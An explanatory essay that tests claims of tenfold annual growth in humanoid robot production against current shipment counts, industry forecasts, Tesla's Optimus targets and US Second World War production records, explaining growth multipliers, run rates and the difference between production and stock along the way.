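# Tenfold growth a year in robot and industrial production, compared with historical growth

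## What growth of tenfold a year means

Robot production has mostly grown at the ordinary pace of manufactured goods. Factories worldwide installed just over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Some people who forecast the effects of advanced AI expect robot production to grow tenfold every year for several years. They reason that manufacturers could sell as many robots as they could make if the robots could do most manual work. They also argue that countries have raised output extremely quickly before when they wanted a product badly enough, usually citing the Second World War.

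An online exchange from January 2025 contains both the claim and an early doubt about it. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had published some rough estimates of how fast robots could join the workforce. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, put production of humanoid robots (robots with a roughly human body) at perhaps 10,000 a year, and thought that converted car factories might lift it to a billion a year in under five years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied in the comments under *How quickly could robots scale up* on the forum LessWrong. He imagined a repeat of the war, run entirely by humans, in which everyone for some reason believes that humanoid robots are the key to victory. After a brief look at the data, he read wartime production of combat aircraft as a tenfold rise in one to two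 years, tapering off to something like a doubling every year. From this he inferred tenfold annual growth in humanoids "for a couple years", and in the next sentence went from 10,000 a year to a billion a year five years later. Both sentences end in question marks, and he introduced them as wild guesses. (His guess for a world with superintelligent AI in charge was much faster.)

Todd roughly agreed about the human-only case. He expected profit margins of 90 to 99% at first, which would give companies a huge incentive to expand, but thought incentives and coordination were probably stronger in the war. He also said that tenfold growth for five years running sounded like a lot, and that wartime growth had not quite matched it.

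"Not quite" understates the gap. By Kokotajlo's reading, the war brought one tenfold rise and then a run of doublings. Five tenfold rises in a row would be a 100,000-fold increase, which is far more growth.

### Multipliers, doubling times and growth rates

The annual multiplier is one year's output divided by the previous year's. If a factory makes 10,000 robots one year and 28,000 the next, its annual multiplier is 2.8, or 2.8x. Writing *m* for the multiplier, the other common measures follow from it:

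- percentage growth = (*m* − 1) × 100
- doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln *m*
- continuous growth rate per year = ln *m*

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The continuous rate is convenient because it can be added up across periods. The sum of each period's rate times its length in years equals the natural logarithm of the overall growth factor.

| Annual multiplier | Percentage growth | Doubling time | Continuous rate, per year | Time to grow tenfold | Share of all units ever made that date from the latest year |
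|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 30% | 31.7 months | 0.26 | 8.8 years | 23% |
| 2x | 100% | 12 months | 0.69 | 3.3 years | 50% |
| 2.8x | 180% | 8.1 months | 1.03 | 2.2 years | 64% |
| 4x | 300% | 6 months | 1.39 | 1.7 years | 75% |
| 10x | 900% | 3.6 months | 2.30 | 1 year | 90% |

Each of the slower rates has a real example. Todd notes that many large companies have sustained growth of 30% a year, and that there were many years in which Tesla more than doubled its car production. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report by the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) give 2.8x as a wartime multiplier for American fighter planes. They also estimate that humanoid production doubled every six months between 2022 and 2025, which is 4x a year. At 10x a year, production would double in a little over half the time recently needed by humanoids, the fastest-growing kind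 of robot.

People often mix these measures up. On Tesla's January 2025 earnings call, transcribed in *Elon Musk reveals massive plans for Tesla and Optimus* (Steiner, 2025), Musk said that the company aspired to raise production of its humanoid robot, Optimus, by an order of magnitude per year, though perhaps it would manage only half an order of magnitude. He illustrated this with a factor of 5 per year, which he then called 500%. These are three different rates. Half an order of magnitude is the square root of ten, or about 3.2x. A factor of 5 is growth of 400%, and growth of 500% is a factor of 6. Musk's internal plan for 2025 was roughly 10,000 robots, and he spoke of reaching 100 million a year before very long. That increase would take four years at 10x, 5.1 years at 6x, 5.7 years at 5x and eight years at 3.2x.

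The same problem occurs in news reports. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) cites Counterpoint Research's finding that shipments rose nearly 300% in the first half of 2026, which is a multiplier of almost 4, not 3. Counterpoint also expects more than 50,000 units for the full year, "up 2.1 times from a year ago", which could mean 2.1 or 3.1 times the 2025 figure. It almost certainly means 3.1, since Denain and Rivière put 2025 production at about 16,000.

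### Production and stock

Production is the number of units made in a year, and the stock is the number in existence. For an established product, the stock can be much larger than a year's production. The International Federation of Robotics counts 5 million industrial robots at work, so the 2025 installations were about 12% of the stock. The stock grew by only 9% because some older machines left service.

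When the stock of robots is large, it also grows more slowly than production at first. Suppose yearly installations of industrial robots jumped tenfold, to 6 million. The stock would rise from 5 million to about 11 million, a little more than doubling. A second tenfold jump would add 60 million and multiply the stock by about 6.5. The stock would not grow nearly as fast as production until the third year. *The industrial explosion*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, measures speed by the time the world's robot population takes to double, and finds that the latest doubling took six years. That corresponds to growth in the stock of about 1.12x a year, and it should not be compared directly with a doubling time for annual production.

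When production of a new product grows steadily at tenfold a year, the stock is mostly the latest year's output. If this year's production is *P* and production has long grown by a factor of *m* a year, last year's production was *P*/*m*, the year before's was *P*/*m*², and so on. These sum to *P* × *m*/(*m* − 1), so the latest year's share is 1 − 1/*m*. At tenfold growth that share is 90%, and units more than two years old make up 1% of everything ever built.

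At tenfold growth a year, a joint that tends to fail after two years of work would have had time to fail in only one robot out of a hundred. The manufacturer would have built the other ninety-nine before learning much about the problem. Durability also hardly affects the size of the stock while growth is this fast. Kokotajlo suggested that a minimal useful robot might wear out after a year, while Todd assumed an average life of three years. The three-year robot gives a stock only 11% larger than the one-year robot at this growth rate, compared with three times as large once production levels off.

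The Chinese company AgiBot is a milder real case. It shipped just over 5,100 humanoids in 2025, according to a count by the consultancy Omdia reported in Xinhua's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026). By September 2026 it had made 20,000 in total, and it had shipped 9,700 in the first half of that year, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Shipments are not quite the same as production, so the share is approximate, but AgiBot had made between half and three quarters of all its humanoids in the previous nine months.

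Cumulative production, the total ever made, also affects price. In many industries, unit cost falls by a roughly fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, a pattern called the experience curve. Todd uses a 20% fall per doubling, the figure for solar energy, and cites estimates of 5 to 40% for other industries. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, and 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.11, so a $100,000 robot would fall to roughly $10,000. At 10x a year, cumulative production doubles 3.3 times annually, and cost would halve every year. At 2x a year, cost would fall by 20% a year. The percentage comes from observation and varies widely between products, so extrapolating it over several orders of magnitude gives a rough estimate at best.

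### Capacity and run rates

Capacity is what existing factories could make in a year at full use, and it can be far above what they do make. The U.S. Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* statistics treat capacity as "sustainable maximum output", meaning the most a plant can keep up on a realistic work schedule, allowing for normal downtime and assuming that enough inputs arrive. Output divided by capacity gives the utilization rate. The assumption about inputs matters for robots because a finished assembly line may still lack motors and gears.

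Planned capacity can far exceed output, as with Tesla's Optimus robot. In October 2026 Tesla announced that production had begun in Fremont, California. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* describes the space as sized for one million units a year, and Musk said that most of the equipment for that capacity was already there. But Tesla lists the line as being in its initial ramp-up (the period in which production of a new product rises quickly), and has released no count of robots made, as Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) points out. Omdia puts Tesla's humanoid shipments for 2025 between 150 and 500. Treating the planned million as output would therefore imply that production had grown at least two-thousandfold in a year.

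Run rates cause a subtler error. A run rate is output over a short period, such as a week or a month, scaled up to a full year. On the same January 2025 call, Musk said that Tesla had delivered cars at an annualized rate of nearly 2 million, which is four times the nearly 500,000 delivered in one quarter. A run rate is close to actual annual output when sales are fairly level, but it can be far off when they are climbing steeply. Tesla's target for Optimus is 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, which iProfesional's *Así es el plan de Tesla para producir robots humanoides* (2026) converts to 1.04 million a year, if the factory holds that pace for 52 weeks. A factory that first reached 20,000 a week in December 2027 would have made far fewer than a million robots that year.

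The faster output grows, the more a year-end run rate exceeds the year's total. If output climbs smoothly at 2x a year, December's run rate is about 1.35 times the calendar year's total. At 10x a year, it is about 2.3 times the total, so comparing it with the previous year's total makes growth look like 23x when it is actually 10x. Denain and Rivière's forecasts for the end of 2030 are annualized rates, so the number of robots made during 2030 would be lower.

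Companies also miss run-rate targets. Tesla planned to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by December 2017, a run rate of 260,000 a year, and got there in the summer of 2018, according to Fortune (2026). A delay of about half a year is not unusual for a new car, but on a path of tenfold annual growth it would put output behind plan by a factor of 3.2.

### From 10,000 robots a year to a billion

Kokotajlo's example is a good one to work through, because the numbers are round. Going from 10,000 a year to a billion a year is an increase of 100,000 times, or five orders of magnitude. At a steady 10x a year, production runs as follows:

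- at the start, 10,000
- after one year, 100,000
- after two years, 1 million
- after three years, 10 million
- after four years, 100 million
- after five years, 1 billion

For any other steady yearly multiplier *m*, the number of years needed to grow 100,000-fold is ln 100,000 divided by ln *m*, or 11.5 divided by the continuous growth rate. At 2x a year, that is 16.6 years. Todd's post gives 17, because yearly doubling reaches about 655 million after sixteen years and passes a billion during the seventeenth.

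Kokotajlo describes wartime production as growing fast at first and then doubling every year. On that pattern, if production rises tenfold in each of the first two years, it reaches 1 million. The remaining factor of 1,000 takes ten doublings, so reaching 1 billion takes about twelve years in total. If the first tenfold rise instead takes two years, the slow end of his range for aircraft, production is at 100,000 when the doublings begin. The remaining factor of 10,000 takes 13.3 doublings, for a total of about fifteen years.

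| Path from 10,000 a year | Production after five years | Years to reach a billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10x every year | 1 billion | 5 |
| 10x for two years, then 2x | 8 million | 12.0 |
| 10x for one year, then 2x | 1.6 million | 14.3 |
| One tenfold rise over two years, then 2x | 800,000 | 15.3 |
| 2x every year | 320,000 | 16.6 |
| 1.3x every year | 37,000 | 43.9 |

The wartime pattern, as Kokotajlo described it, leads to a billion robots a year in fourteen or fifteen years. His more generous version for robots, with "a couple" of tenfold years, leads there in twelve. Getting there in five requires tenfold growth every year. At the five-year mark, steady tenfold growth gives a billion robots a year, 125 times the 8 million in the more generous version. These two paths are identical for the first two years, so nobody could tell from production totals in those years which one the industry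 was on.

This is why the length of the fast phase matters as much as its rate. Total growth depends on the continuous rate multiplied by the time it lasts, so two years at 10x and four years at 3.2x both give a hundredfold increase. Each extra year of tenfold growth before growth returns to doubling brings forward the date of reaching a billion by 2.3 years. With four tenfold years before the slowdown, reaching a billion takes 7.3 years instead of twelve.

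When a forecast gives only a date, the same calculation can give the implied growth rate. In the LessWrong discussion, Todd put a standard trajectory at 20 to 30 years at the long end. Growth of five orders of magnitude works out to about 1.8x a year over 20 years, or about 1.5x a year over 30. Either would still be an impressive rate for any industry to average over decades.

Each successive year of tenfold growth may also be harder than the last, because suppliers and builders have to deliver ten times as many additional units. The first year adds 90,000 robots to annual production, and the fifth adds 900 million. Denain and Rivière make a similar point about the recent growth of humanoids, which they regard as probably anomalous. They say that going from a few hundred units to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million.

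The starting figure is also open to dispute. Todd asked whether today's humanoids should count, since they may be too clumsy for many of the jobs that limit robot production, and it might take humans a decade or more to reach 10,000 sufficiently good robots a year. Kokotajlo, speaking as a non-expert, had the impression that software had been the bottleneck and that a hand as dexterous as a human one was difficult but doable. He also thought that cars and humanoids share most of their basic components, so the conversion would be a smaller leap than Todd feared. If Todd's worry is right, the five years of growth have not yet begun. If the true starting point is 1,000 adequate robots a year, reaching the same level of production takes another year at 10x annual growth, or another 3.3 years at 2x.

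Production has so far fallen behind the tenfold path. If 2025 is taken as the year of 10,000 humanoids, 2026 would need 100,000, and Counterpoint expects a little over half of that. Kokotajlo's guess assumed a wartime effort that no country has made, so the shortfall does not refute it. But starting from Counterpoint's 2026 figure, production would have to grow by an average of about 12x a year to reach a billion a year by 2030.

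## How many robots are made now, and how fast the number is growing

Denain and Rivière's estimates for five kinds of robot add up to about 50 million units in 2025. Most were robot vacuum cleaners and drones, and only about one in 3,000 was a humanoid. The first two columns of figures below are theirs, and the other two are calculated from the doubling times.

| Kind of robot | Production in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 | Annual multiplier | Time to grow tenfold |
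|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 4.0x | 1.7 years |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged) | 81,000 | 10 months | 2.3x | 2.8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 1.29x | 9.1 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months | 1.22x | 11.6 years |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 1.09x | 27 years |

Only humanoid and quadruped production more than doubles each year. Quadruped production grew from a few thousand to 81,000 as buyers used them for inspection, security and surveillance, and Chinese makers undercut the American company Boston Dynamics' prices by more than 90%. Production of robotic arms, the oldest category, was already close to hundreds of thousands a year in the 1990s. After a long plateau, China's factories set off new growth in the 2010s.

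China still accounts for nearly all the growth in industrial robot installations. Its installations rose by almost 60,000 in 2025, about as much as the world total, while Japan, Germany and Italy all installed fewer than the year before. The International Federation of Robotics forecasts 655,000 installations worldwide in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, or growth of about 1.08x a year from 2025. Consumer sales of household robots are growing faster. They rose 37% in 2025 to 34.2 million, according to the Federation's press release in Notimérica's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

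### Why humanoid growth is a poor guide

Denain and Rivière call the humanoid trend anomalous, partly because it starts from so few robots. UBTECH, a humanoid maker in Shenzhen, shows how a small base can produce a high growth rate. It sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to РБК-Україна's *Гуманоїд кожні 10 хвилин*, a rise of 1,947% (about 20x), which implies about 45 sales a year earlier. Its sales of humanoids of all sizes rose by only 268% (3.7x), to 16,123, but that was an increase of about 11,700 robots, compared with fewer than 900 for full-size humanoids.

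The other reason is that most of the demand comes from research and marketing, because most of today's humanoids can do little useful work. A laboratory that wants a few robots to study will not later order thousands, and sales to laboratories are a poor guide to how many a warehouse would order if the robots worked well.

The mix of buyers is changing, though it is hard to say by how much. Entertainment, performance, research and data collection still took more than 60% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). 世界新聞網's *全球人形機器人 中包辦97%產量* (2026) puts guiding visitors and helping shoppers at about 19%, manufacturing at 13% and warehousing at 5%. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites another research firm, Smart Analytics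 Global, which puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70%, up from about 50% a year earlier. The two firms' figures are hard to reconcile unless Smart Analytics counts a lot of paid entertainment or data collection as commercial use.

Most of the added shipments in the third quarter went to parks, shops and other public places, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in Chimelong's theme parks by the end of the year. Factories and warehouses were still running trials, and Counterpoint expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

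Denain and Rivière think growth could stay fast if humanoid robots become useful and there is investment in highly automated production lines and well-organised supply chains, which makers have not needed so far. But their own scenario assumes that the doubling time lengthens to about nine months by the end of 2027, which is 2.5x a year.

They also calculate that if the present trend continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids in 2031. That figure fits the total ever made better than a single year's output. Tenfold annual growth from the same base would mean 16 billion humanoids made in 2031 alone, or about two for every person alive.

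### Rival counts for 2025

Counts of humanoid robots for 2025 range from about 7,000 to more than 18,000. The low figure comes from the International Federation of Robotics, which counts only full-size models, above 140 cm, sold for commercial and professional purposes beyond research and entertainment. It excludes consumer and military robots, as The Business Times' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) explains, but can include robots without legs. The Federation's service-robot figures come from 238 suppliers, and it does not scale them up to represent the whole industry.

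The Federation seems to apply its rule about purpose loosely. Susanne Bieller, its secretary general, told Reuters that research institutions had bought many of these robots, as had companies that wanted to use them to generate data for AI models. Carmakers were running pilots with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" of humanoids per plant.

Denain and Rivière's figure of 16,000 is an estimate of production, and it includes the robots that people buy for research and publicity. The Swiss bank UBS has a higher figure, 18,600, for worldwide shipments, nearly 10,000 of them from the Chinese companies Unitree and AgiBot, according to Wallstreetcn's *UBS* (2026). Other research firms' counts are closer together than the Federation's and UBS's:

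- Omdia counted about 13,000 shipments, in TechNode's *China’s AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026).
- Counterpoint counted 16,000 installations, in Bug's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica* (2026).
- The market researcher IDC estimated about 18,000 shipments, in Jiemian's *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments at about 18,000 units in 2025*.

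These firms mostly agree about the two largest makers. AgiBot and Unitree together shipped about 9,400 humanoids by Omdia's count, and about 9,300 if Counterpoint's market shares are right. The firms disagree about the combined total for all other makers, which is about 3,600 robots according to Omdia, 6,700 according to Counterpoint and at least 8,600 according to UBS. A count could miss many small makers, since China alone has more than 140 humanoid manufacturers, according to Global Times. The same article puts Chinese shipments for 2025 at 14,400, or about eight in ten worldwide, which implies a world total of about 18,000.

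### The first nine months of 2026

Counts for the first half of 2026 vary even more. Smart Analytics counted 19,100 humanoids worldwide and Counterpoint more than 22,000. China's Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, an industry body, claims more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). A different Chinese industry committee counted more than 40,000, according to Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). Both the committee and Smart Analytics give China about 97% of the market, although the committee's estimate of the market's size is about twice as large.

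Small robots may explain much of the gap. Counterpoint counts roughly 1,000 UBTECH humanoids in the half-year, close to the 921 full-size ones the company sold. If Counterpoint had included all 16,123 humanoids UBTECH sold, its world total would have been about 37,000, not far from the Chinese committee's figure. Neither way of counting is wrong, but they cover different products. The 921 full-size robots were 6% of the humanoids UBTECH sold but brought in 46% of the company's revenue.

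The sources agree much more closely about growth. Counterpoint reports a rise of nearly 300%, or about 4x, which implies that makers shipped about 5,500 robots in the first half of 2025. Smart Analytics' count rose from 5,100 to 19,100, or 3.7x. WAM's report describes the same figures as "more than triple", and Hindustan Times' *Humanoid Robots, a new Gemini and OpenAI’s house of disorder* (2026) describes them as a surge of 272%, both of which are correct.

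Growth rates become unreliable when the two counts come from different sources. The Business Times' article gives the Federation's count of 7,000 for 2025 and a Bank of America forecast of 90,000 for 2026. Dividing the second by the first gives growth of 13x, which would exceed the tenfold claim. UBS's figures for the same two years, 18,600 and a forecast of 30,000, give 1.6x. Almost all of the difference between 13x and 1.6x comes from what each organisation counts and how optimistic its forecasters are.

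Mixing sources can also hide growth. Counterpoint's count of shipments rose by about 45%, from an average of 11,000 a quarter in the first half of 2026 to just over 16,000 in the third quarter. Shipments would seem to have fallen if that third-quarter count were compared with the Chinese committee's figure for the first half, which was 40,000, or an average of 20,000 a quarter.

That increase suggests some slowing. The middle of the third quarter is four and a half months after the middle of the first half, and growth of 45% in that time is about 2.7x a year. One quarter is weak evidence, since deliveries can bunch up. But Counterpoint's nine-month total is now just over 38,000, and if the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year will end at about 54,000, or 3.4x its count for 2025. The second half of 2026 would then be about 3x the second half of 2025, down from 4x in the first half.

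Revenue grew much faster at AgiBot than at Unitree. AgiBot took in nearly 2 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, almost double its revenue for all of 2025. Unitree's revenue, which also includes its quadrupeds, rose by 56% in the first nine months.

### Forecasts for 2026 and 2030

Forecasters have raised their numbers several times. In January, Morgan Stanley forecast 14,000 robots for China in 2026. It later doubled that forecast, then raised it again in June, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). The June figure was 50,000, according to *China's robot rush* (Chen, 2026). UBS forecast 30,000 worldwide, or 40,000 in its optimistic case. Its analyst considered 30,000 conservative, according to Yicai Global's *Repeat Purchase Rate Is Top Indicator to Evaluate Humanoid Robot Industry*. By Counterpoint's count, makers had passed 30,000 by the end of September.

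Three forecasters give figures for both 2026 and 2030:

| Forecaster | 2026 | 2030 | Implied annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 90,000 | 1.2 million | 1.9x |
| Smart Analytics Global | 60,000 | 500,000 | 1.7x |
| Morgan Stanley (China only) | 50,000 | 446,000 | 1.7x |

IDC similarly forecasts shipments of more than 510,000 in 2030, or growth of nearly 95% a year from its 2025 figure. So all four forecasters expect humanoid shipments to less than double each year on average. If shipments grew tenfold from 2026 to 2027, they would already reach roughly the level that three of the forecasters expect in 2030.

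Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2026 more than tripled in half a year, so the 2030 figures could easily be too low as well. Those 2030 figures also depend on a large change in who buys humanoids. Early in 2026, Counterpoint expected logistics, manufacturing and the car industry to account for 72% of installations in 2027, but manufacturing and warehousing together accounted for 18% in the first half of 2026.

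Denain and Rivière give higher numbers, but for a scenario in which robots suddenly become able to do most manual work. If that happened at the end of 2027, they think production could plausibly reach an annualized 5 to 10 million humanoids by the end of 2030, provided that suppliers of precision gears expanded aggressively. They assume production of 200,000 a year at the end of 2027, so it would have to grow 2.9x to 3.7x a year. Even with nearly unlimited demand, that is about as fast as the industry is growing now, though from a much larger base.

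### Tesla's tenfold target

Tesla came closest to adopting tenfold growth as a plan. Musk planned to make 10,000 Optimus robots in 2025. In January 2025 he projected 50,000 to 100,000 for 2026, according to The Next Web's *Musk says Optimus will be the hardest product Tesla has ever scaled* (2026). At a staff meeting in March he said he hoped to make 50,000 in 2026, or ten "legions" of 5,000 each, according to Hetzner's *Tesla's CEO Elon Musk returns to rally his troops* (2025). UBS lists his targets as 50,000 in 2026 and 500,000 in 2027. The 2026 goal was five to ten times the plan for 2025, and the 2027 goal was ten times the lower figure for 2026.

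Musk was also confident that several thousand Optimus robots would be doing useful things by the end of 2025. In January 2026 he said the robot was "still in the R&D phase" and Tesla's factories were not using it in a material way, according to Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026).

Tesla has not published how many robots it built in 2025. Electrek found no evidence of even hundreds. Omdia estimates that Tesla shipped 150 to 500, while Counterpoint gives it just under 5% of 16,000 installations, which is almost 800, or about 8% of Tesla's plan. The Next Web mentions more than a thousand third-generation robots collecting data in Tesla's plants in January 2026, but that is hard to reconcile with Tesla's statement the same month that it had yet to unveil that generation.

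Musk became much more cautious about Optimus production during 2026. On the first-quarter earnings call he said production would begin in late July or August, but he gave no volume target for the year and called the production rate "literally impossible to predict", according to Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026). Optimus has about 10,000 unique parts, all new to mass production, and Musk said output would move only as fast as the "least lucky, slowest, dumbest part" among them. By a rough calculation, if each part independently had a 99.99% chance of being ready on a given day, the chance that all 10,000 were ready would be only 37%.

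On the second-quarter call he warned investors that production would follow the usual curve of a new product, but that the flat early stretch might last longer than they hoped. He said Optimus would be harder to scale up than anything Tesla had made before. Tesla also dropped its references to mass production of Optimus from that quarter's presentation.

A flat start does not rule out tenfold growth. A production line that went from 100 robots a month to 1,000 would still look almost flat on a chart scaled for the planned capacity of a million a year. Missing the 2025 target also makes tenfold growth in 2026 easier. If Tesla made between 150 and 800 robots in 2025, it would need to make 1,500 to 8,000 in 2026, which is still fewer than it had planned for 2025.

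Some of Musk's other statements imply slower growth. In 2025 he said he would be "shocked" if Tesla were not making 100,000 Optimus robots a month within five years. That is 1.2 million a year, 120 times the 2025 plan, and production would have to grow 2.6-fold a year to reach it in five years. His pay package rewards him for delivering one million robots within a decade. If Tesla made 50,000 in 2026 and production then grew tenfold a year, it would pass a million in 2028.

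### How far this is from tenfold growth

Humanoid robot shipments probably grew faster in 2025 than in any other recent year. IDC estimates that they rose by about 508%, to 6.1 times the previous year's level, which implies a base of about 3,000 robots. At that rate, tenfold growth would take about 15 months. At the 3.4x annual growth that Counterpoint's figures suggest for 2026, it would take almost two years.

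Makers would have to ship 160,000 humanoids in 2026 for shipments to grow tenfold that year by Counterpoint's count. They had shipped about 38,000 by the end of September, so they would need to ship another 122,000 in the last three months, nearly eight times as many as in the previous three. If they instead ship 54,000 in 2026, they would have to ship 1.6 million in 2027, about 30 times as many, to catch up with tenfold annual growth. That is more than Bank of America, the most optimistic of these forecasters, expects in 2030.

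## Production in the Second World War

American factories made nearly 16 times as many military aircraft in 1944 as in 1940. Measured by airframe weight, which leaves out the engines, they made 45 times as much. Kokotajlo had this record in mind when he suggested that humanoid production could grow tenfold a year. Over those four years, though, average annual growth was about 2x by number of aircraft and 2.6x by airframe weight.

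The aircraft figures below come from *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces. The tank figures come from *Procurement* (Crawford and Cook, 1952), a collection of Army statistics. The penicillin figures come from HistoryNet. Annual multipliers are in brackets.

| Year | Military aircraft | Combat aircraft only | Airframe weight, million pounds | Tanks | Penicillin, billion units |
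|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,141 | | | | |
| 1940 | 6,086 (2.8x) | 2,986 | 25 | 331 | |
| 1941 | 19,433 (3.2x) | 9,258 (3.1x) | 90 (3.7x) | 4,052 (12x) | |
| 1942 | 47,836 (2.5x) | 24,864 (2.7x) | 315 (3.5x) | 24,997 (6.2x) | |
| 1943 | 85,898 (1.8x) | 54,077 (2.2x) | 759 (2.4x) | 29,497 (1.2x) | 21 |
| 1944 | 96,318 (1.1x) | 74,135 (1.4x) | 1,101 (1.5x) | 17,565 (0.6x) | 1,633 (78x) |
| 1945 | 46,001 to August | | 580 to August | 11,968 (0.7x) | 7,052 (4.3x) |

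The 1940 figure for tanks covers the 18 months from July 1939, so the true multiplier for 1941 was 12x or more.

Synthetic rubber production grew faster than aircraft production. Japan's conquests had cut off 90% of America's natural rubber, and synthetic production rose from 8,000 long tons in 1941 to 753,000 in 1944, according to the War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945). That is 94x in three years, or an average of 4.5x a year. Production may have grown tenfold in one of those years, but growth in the other two would then have averaged about 3x a year.

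The Army's total purchases grew fastest in the year to the third quarter of 1942, when they rose about fourfold. Crawford and Cook put the value of War Department deliveries at $5.5 billion in that quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier.

### Years of tenfold growth

Tanks had a tenfold year in 1941 and penicillin had one in 1944. Aircraft never came close. Crawford and Cook's tables also include narrower classes of weapon that grew at least tenfold in a year:

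| Product | Year of the jump | Output the year before | Multiplier that year | Next year | Year after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tanks | 1941 | 331 or fewer | 12x or more | 6.2x | 1.2x |
| Medium tanks | 1941 | 6 or fewer | 240x or more | 9.6x | 1.5x |
| Portable flamethrowers | 1942 | 23 | 69x | 4.7x | 2.7x |
| Self-propelled gun carriages | 1942 | 87 | 131x | 1.8x | 0.5x |
| Heavy tanks | 1943 | 1 | 35x | 1.5x | 44x |
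| Penicillin | 1944 | 21 billion units | 78x | 4.3x | about 2.1x |

The last penicillin figure is an average for 1945 to 1949, based on the 1949 output given by the Bangladesh Post.

Production of every weapon in this table started below 350 a year, and none grew tenfold two years in a row. Medium tanks came closest, with production growing 9.6x in the second year. Heavy tank production jumped twice, but the second jump, in 1945, started from 54 tanks and came too late for much of the fighting.

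Humanoid makers produced about 16,000 robots in 2025. Annual production of tanks and of combat aircraft each passed that number during 1942. In 1943, tank production grew by a factor of 1.2 and combat aircraft production by a factor of 2.2. Crawford and Cook attribute the slower growth of Army procurement that year to shortages of workers, materials and factories.

DDT, then a new insecticide, is the best wartime example of sustained growth above tenfold a year. The War Production Board reports that output rose from 1,000 pounds a month in April 1943 to 200,000 at the beginning of 1944 and 2 million at the end of that year. That is a two-thousandfold increase in about 20 months, though the last tenfold rise took a full year. But DDT is a bulk chemical and, unlike a robot, needs no assembly.

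### Testing the aircraft comparison

Kokotajlo interpreted the record for combat aircraft as a tenfold rise in production in one to two years, followed by something like a doubling every year. The number produced rose 8.3x between 1940 and 1942. At 1943's growth rate, reaching ten times the 1940 level would have taken about three more months, so the tenfold rise took roughly 2.2 years. Measured by airframe weight and counting all types of military aircraft, it took about 1.8 years.

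His slower figure of two years is therefore about right, but his faster figure of one year is wrong on either measure. The doubling he described lasted one year, 1943. Growth then fell to 1.4x by number and 1.5x by weight, and after March 1944 the number of planes made each month fell as the services cut their orders.

The record does not support the tenfold annual growth he inferred from it. In their best years, combat aircraft production grew 3.1x by number and total airframe production grew 3.7x by weight. Heavy bomber production grew much faster in 1942, by 8.2x in number and 9.6x in weight, but from a base of only 313 planes. It grew 3.7x in 1943 and 1.7x in 1944.

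If humanoid robot production grew as fast as airframe production, measured by weight, did between 1940 and 1944, output would rise from 16,000 robots in 2025 to about 720,000 in 2029. Tenfold annual growth would bring 2029 output to 160 million.

Weight is probably a better measure of factory output than the number of aircraft. The average American military plane weighed under 3,500 pounds at the start of 1941 and almost 11,000 at the end of 1944, as production moved from trainers to bombers and transports. German factories, by contrast, made nearly 60% more aircraft in 1944 than in 1943, but only 23% more by weight, because they were building small fighters to defend the country. Counts of humanoid robots similarly overstate growth in output when small, cheap models make up most of the increase.

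Counts of finished aircraft also overstated early American production. The White House wanted as many complete planes as possible, and manufacturers sometimes kept to schedule by neglecting spare parts. By the summer of 1941 the Air Corps was using about a fifth of its new planes to supply parts for others.

The other major powers expanded much more slowly, though they needed aircraft at least as badly. In *The Production Record*'s figures for 1939 to 1944, Britain, Germany and Japan never doubled their aircraft production in a year. Britain came closest, multiplying its production by 1.9 in 1940. All three started the war producing more aircraft than the United States, and Germany and Japan were bombed. Still, strong demand alone evidently was not enough to double production in a year.

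### How the factories expanded

The expansion began well before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. From 1938, Congress funded "educational orders", which were meant to teach companies to make weapons, and from June 1940 it also funded efforts to speed up production. The British were buying too, and agreed to limit their aircraft purchases to types that the American services used. In March 1941, the Lend-Lease Act let the government supply its future allies directly. War Department deliveries more than quadrupled between the third quarter of 1940 and the last quarter of 1941.

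The main designs were also several years old by then. Boeing started designing the B-17 in 1934, and the B-24 dates from 1938. For five important planes begun after 1938, the time from the start of design to the 500th delivery averaged about three years. The huge increase in heavy bombers in 1942 therefore followed years of design and development. A forecast for robots that starts from today's prototypes would also have to include the years of development before mass production.

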